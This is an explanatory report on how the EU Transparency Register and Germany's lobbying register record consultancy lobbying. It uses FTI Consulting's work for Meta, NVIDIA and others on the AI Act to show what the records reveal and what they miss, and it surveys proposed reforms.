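The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) sets the rules for the EU Transparency Register and has applied to the Parliament, Council and Commission since July 2021. Once a year, a consultancy must list every client it lobbied for in its last financial year, with a fee range and the EU laws or policies it targeted. Newer clients appear by name only. The consultancy also estimates how much staff time goes into lobbying, but only for the office as a whole.

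Clients must also declare the relationship, naming each consultancy and giving its cost in the same ranges. Meta's entry for 2023 should therefore match FTI's. A match would confirm the contract and its approximate value, but would not show what work FTI did for Meta.

The rules don't require a consultancy to break down a client's fee by law, so an outsider can tie a fee to a law only if the consultancy lists a single law for that client. FTI didn't do this for Amazon or Meta.

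The register's broad definition of lobbying includes preparing position papers and amendments, so a consultancy that drafts these for a client has to declare that client even if it never meets an official. This makes the register a better record of behind-the-scenes work than any meeting list, as long as consultancies fill it in honestly.

The checks on registrants' honesty are weak. In 2022, a secretariat drawn from the three institutions had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants, according to a 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. It checked about a third of registrants each year between 2019 and 2022. Until 2021, roughly a quarter of those it checked lost their registration because they were ineligible or had failed to correct their data. The secretariat chose many of the registrants it checked because of complaints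 or set priorities, so the share of bad entries in the whole register is probably lower. Only six removals in those four years followed a complaint and an investigation. The European Ombudsman found maladministration because the secretariat had failed to investigate meaningfully, according to the Court's *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*.

The heaviest penalty is removal from the register with a ban of up to two years. Anyone can complain, but only within a year of the alleged breach, so it is probably too late to challenge what FTI declared for 2023. The secretariat answers to the top civil servants of the three institutions, who take turns as chair. According to the Transparency Register, the Council's holds the chair in 2026.

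### What the German register adds

Germany's lobbying register has been mandatory by law since 1 January 2022. Judging by FTI's entry, it also describes each assignment in much more detail.

| | EU Transparency Register | German lobbying register |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Named | Named |
| Task | No description required | Short description |
| Laws | Listed for each client | Listed for each mandate, or marked as "no specific law" |
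| Fee | One range per client | One range per mandate |
| Staff | Estimate for the whole office | Names for each mandate, including subcontractors |
| Heaviest penalty | Removal and a two-year ban | Fine of up to €50,000 |

The most complete trace of FTI lobbying on anything related to AI is in the September 2025 version of its entry in the Lobbyregister (2025). Unlike later versions, it names the client behind the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The client was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted stricter rules. The institute paid FTI up to €50,000 for 2024, all of it for the treaty work, because the mandate lists no other policy item. One named employee followed the German debate and arranged meetings and events with members of the Bundestag, ministry staff, campaign groups and think tanks.

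The NVIDIA mandate has a single fee range for four policy items, including the AI Act, so even in Germany nobody outside the two companies can tell what NVIDIA paid for work on the Act.

The German entry is also of little use for 2023, because its fees are for 2024 and FTI did not declare the AI Act item until June 2024. When a mandate ends, its details disappear from the current version of the entry, so readers have to know to look through older versions.

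### A worked example: FTI, Meta and general-purpose AI

A reader might want to know whether FTI lobbied for Meta on general-purpose AI in 2023. Meta was clearly interested in the subject, since it sent governments its own proposed wording for much of the Act that year.

FTI's entry in the EU register lists the AI Act among the subjects of its work for Meta. Only work meant to influence policy belongs in the register, so FTI was in effect declaring that it had lobbied on the Act. But the Act covers subjects such as hiring software, policing and the labelling of AI content, and the entry doesn't specify which parts FTI worked on.

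The Commission's meeting lists can add dates and names, because commissioners, their advisers and directors-general have published their meetings since December 2014. The lists show that FTI discussed the AI Act with Werner Stengg in February 2023, but they don't name a client. Stengg should have known who the client was, because the register's code of conduct obliges consultancies to tell officials whom they represent, but the public listing doesn't include this information. In 2023, officials below director-general had no duty to publish their meetings, and one-to-one phone calls didn't count as meetings.

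Until 1 November 2023, only committee chairs and the members handling a law had to publish their scheduled meetings in the Parliament. The duty then extended to all members and their assistants, but only weeks before the political deal on the Act. An entry naming FTI would prove that a meeting took place, but it might well leave out the client. The entries are also hard to search because they are spread over individual members' web pages and aren't included on the register's own website.

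The Council has the thinnest public record of lobbying. Its staff did not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and national diplomats had made only a voluntary commitment. Under a 2021 declaration, each country's ambassador and deputy ambassador to the EU would meet only registered lobbyists, and publish those meetings, while their country chaired the Council and for the six months before. In 2023 this applied to the ambassadors and deputies of Sweden, Spain and Belgium, but not to those of France, Germany and Italy, whose governments resisted rules for foundation models. The declaration did not cover lower-ranking diplomats from any country.

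National records might fill part of this gap. The auditors list Germany and France among eight member states with mandatory lobbying registers and Italy among four with voluntary ones. Spain, which negotiated for the Council in the second half of 2023, is on neither list. French entries could be useful because France's government changed its position during the negotiations. But Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*, a Transparency International EU report, that a single French entry can cover a series of meetings and calls on one subject.

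Freedom-of-information requests can produce the strongest evidence, the original papers and minutes. A request about the February 2023 meeting could reveal FTI's client, if anyone took minutes. But these requests cover only documents that public bodies hold, so FTI's advice to Meta would stay private. Trilogue papers are also slow to come out. De Capitani (2026) filed a 27th request since March 2023 for trilogue agendas and documents, which would show what the negotiators discussed rather than who had advised them.

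In June 2026, FTI's German office still reported in the Lobbyregister, Germany's lobbying register, that its clients mostly do the lobbying themselves. The same is probably true in Brussels, although this is not documented. If so, the meeting records would list only Meta, not FTI.

FTI almost certainly did some lobbying work for Meta on the AI Act in 2023, and Meta's priorities make general-purpose AI a plausible subject. Proof would require meeting minutes that name the client and the topic, a statement from either company, or a leak.

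### Have paid representatives gone unseen?

The evidence on the AI Act itself is thin. It is mainly one anonymous participant's account to Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants can join standard-setting bodies without disclosing their clients. The account doesn't name FTI or any other consultancy. It is still a concern, because the institutions' rules on publishing meetings don't cover the bodies that write the standards.

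There is more evidence on lobbying around the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers online platforms. In March 2024 the Commission held public workshops on whether the largest technology companies were complying with it. For *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank examined nearly 4,000 registrations and linked about one in five to those companies through law firms, consultancies, associations or think tanks. Of the 53 lobbying firms that registered, 22 were working for the companies at the time. According to the study, FTI was among the consultancies that together signed up 28 lobbyists for the workshop on Alphabet, Google's parent company.

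Of these cases, only this one involves FTI, and it doesn't show that FTI hid anything. The study originally reported that none of the lobbying firms had disclosed their ties, but it relied on incomplete documents from the Commission. A later correction states that many participants had disclosed them, and FTI may have been one of those participants. In any case, FTI publicly declared its work for Google in the EU register.

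Silva and colleagues give a better example of a missing client. Lawyers at the firm Latham & Watkins set up lobbying meetings on the Digital Markets Act for Apple, which the firm had not listed as a client in the EU register. The study also shows why a consultancy's apparent help with a Big Tech paper doesn't mean that FTI was behind it. In 2023 Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and TikTok's owner ByteDance used 44 lobbying consultancies between them. One consultancy, Flint, lobbied for Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft on digital and competition issues.

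Allied for Startups' corrected register entry of 2025 concerned its overall lobbying budget and had no reported connection to FTI. The case shows that a complaint can get a wrong figure corrected, but also that the figure can stand for years before anyone complains.

### How much should stay confidential?

Consultancies have a reasonable case for keeping some of their work private. A company that asks whether a planned product would count as high-risk has to describe the product, and its competitors would want to read the answer. The company may also want frank advice about which of its arguments are weak. If such advice were public, companies would probably ask for less of it and might break more rules by accident.

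EU rules already accept part of this argument. They exempt advice on complying with existing law, as the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) reminded lobbyists in a November presentation. The exemption could hardly have covered work on the AI Act in 2023, before the Act became law, but it matters more now. A consultancy does not have to declare explaining the Commission's guidance to a model provider, but it does have to declare trying to change that guidance, and the same people could do both in one phone call.

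The case for secrecy is much weaker for the client's name, the law being lobbied on and the general task. FTI publishes all three in Germany and still had 20 mandates there in December 2025, so disclosing them evidently doesn't drive clients away.

Consultancies also point to their own codes of conduct. FTI attaches one to its entry in the Lobbyregister and belongs to de'ge'pol, the German association of political consultants. Such codes may improve how lobbyists behave, but they are a poor substitute for a register because they don't give outsiders a record to check.

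### What the watchdogs want to change

Most proposed remedies concern meetings. Kergueno and colleagues recommended in 2021 that policymakers at every level meet only registered lobbyists, and that the institutions publish all lobby meetings, including phone calls, on one searchable platform. They also wanted national registers to flag lobbying aimed at EU policy and an independent ethics body to monitor the rules. LobbyControl's 2024 petition, *Jetzt Appell unterschreiben*, also calls for an independent authority "with bite".

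The European Court of Auditors recommended that officials at director level and above meet only registered lobbyists, that the institutions publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place, and that the secretariat check every registrant at least once every three years. It also wanted the register's website to include the Parliament's meetings and the past records of lobbyists who had left the register.

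These changes would have made FTI's meetings in 2023 easier to find. They would reveal little about work that involved no meeting, and they wouldn't show how a fee was divided between laws or which articles a client cared about. Including a description of each task, as Germany does, would help more. Adding the client's name to every published meeting with a consultancy would also be easy, since consultancies already have to tell officials whom they represent.

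Reform has been slow, and the 2021 agreement is still in force. It required a review by July 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025) put that review to national ambassadors for approval in June 2025. In November 2025, a working group of the three institutions published a list of measures to consider "in the event of a review", according to the Transparency Register.

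EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a separate proposal on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). The proposal would make anyone who lobbies in the EU for a non-EU government join a public register. The governments will next negotiate with the Parliament. The rules would not apply to a consultancy's ordinary work for companies such as Meta, Amazon or NVIDIA.
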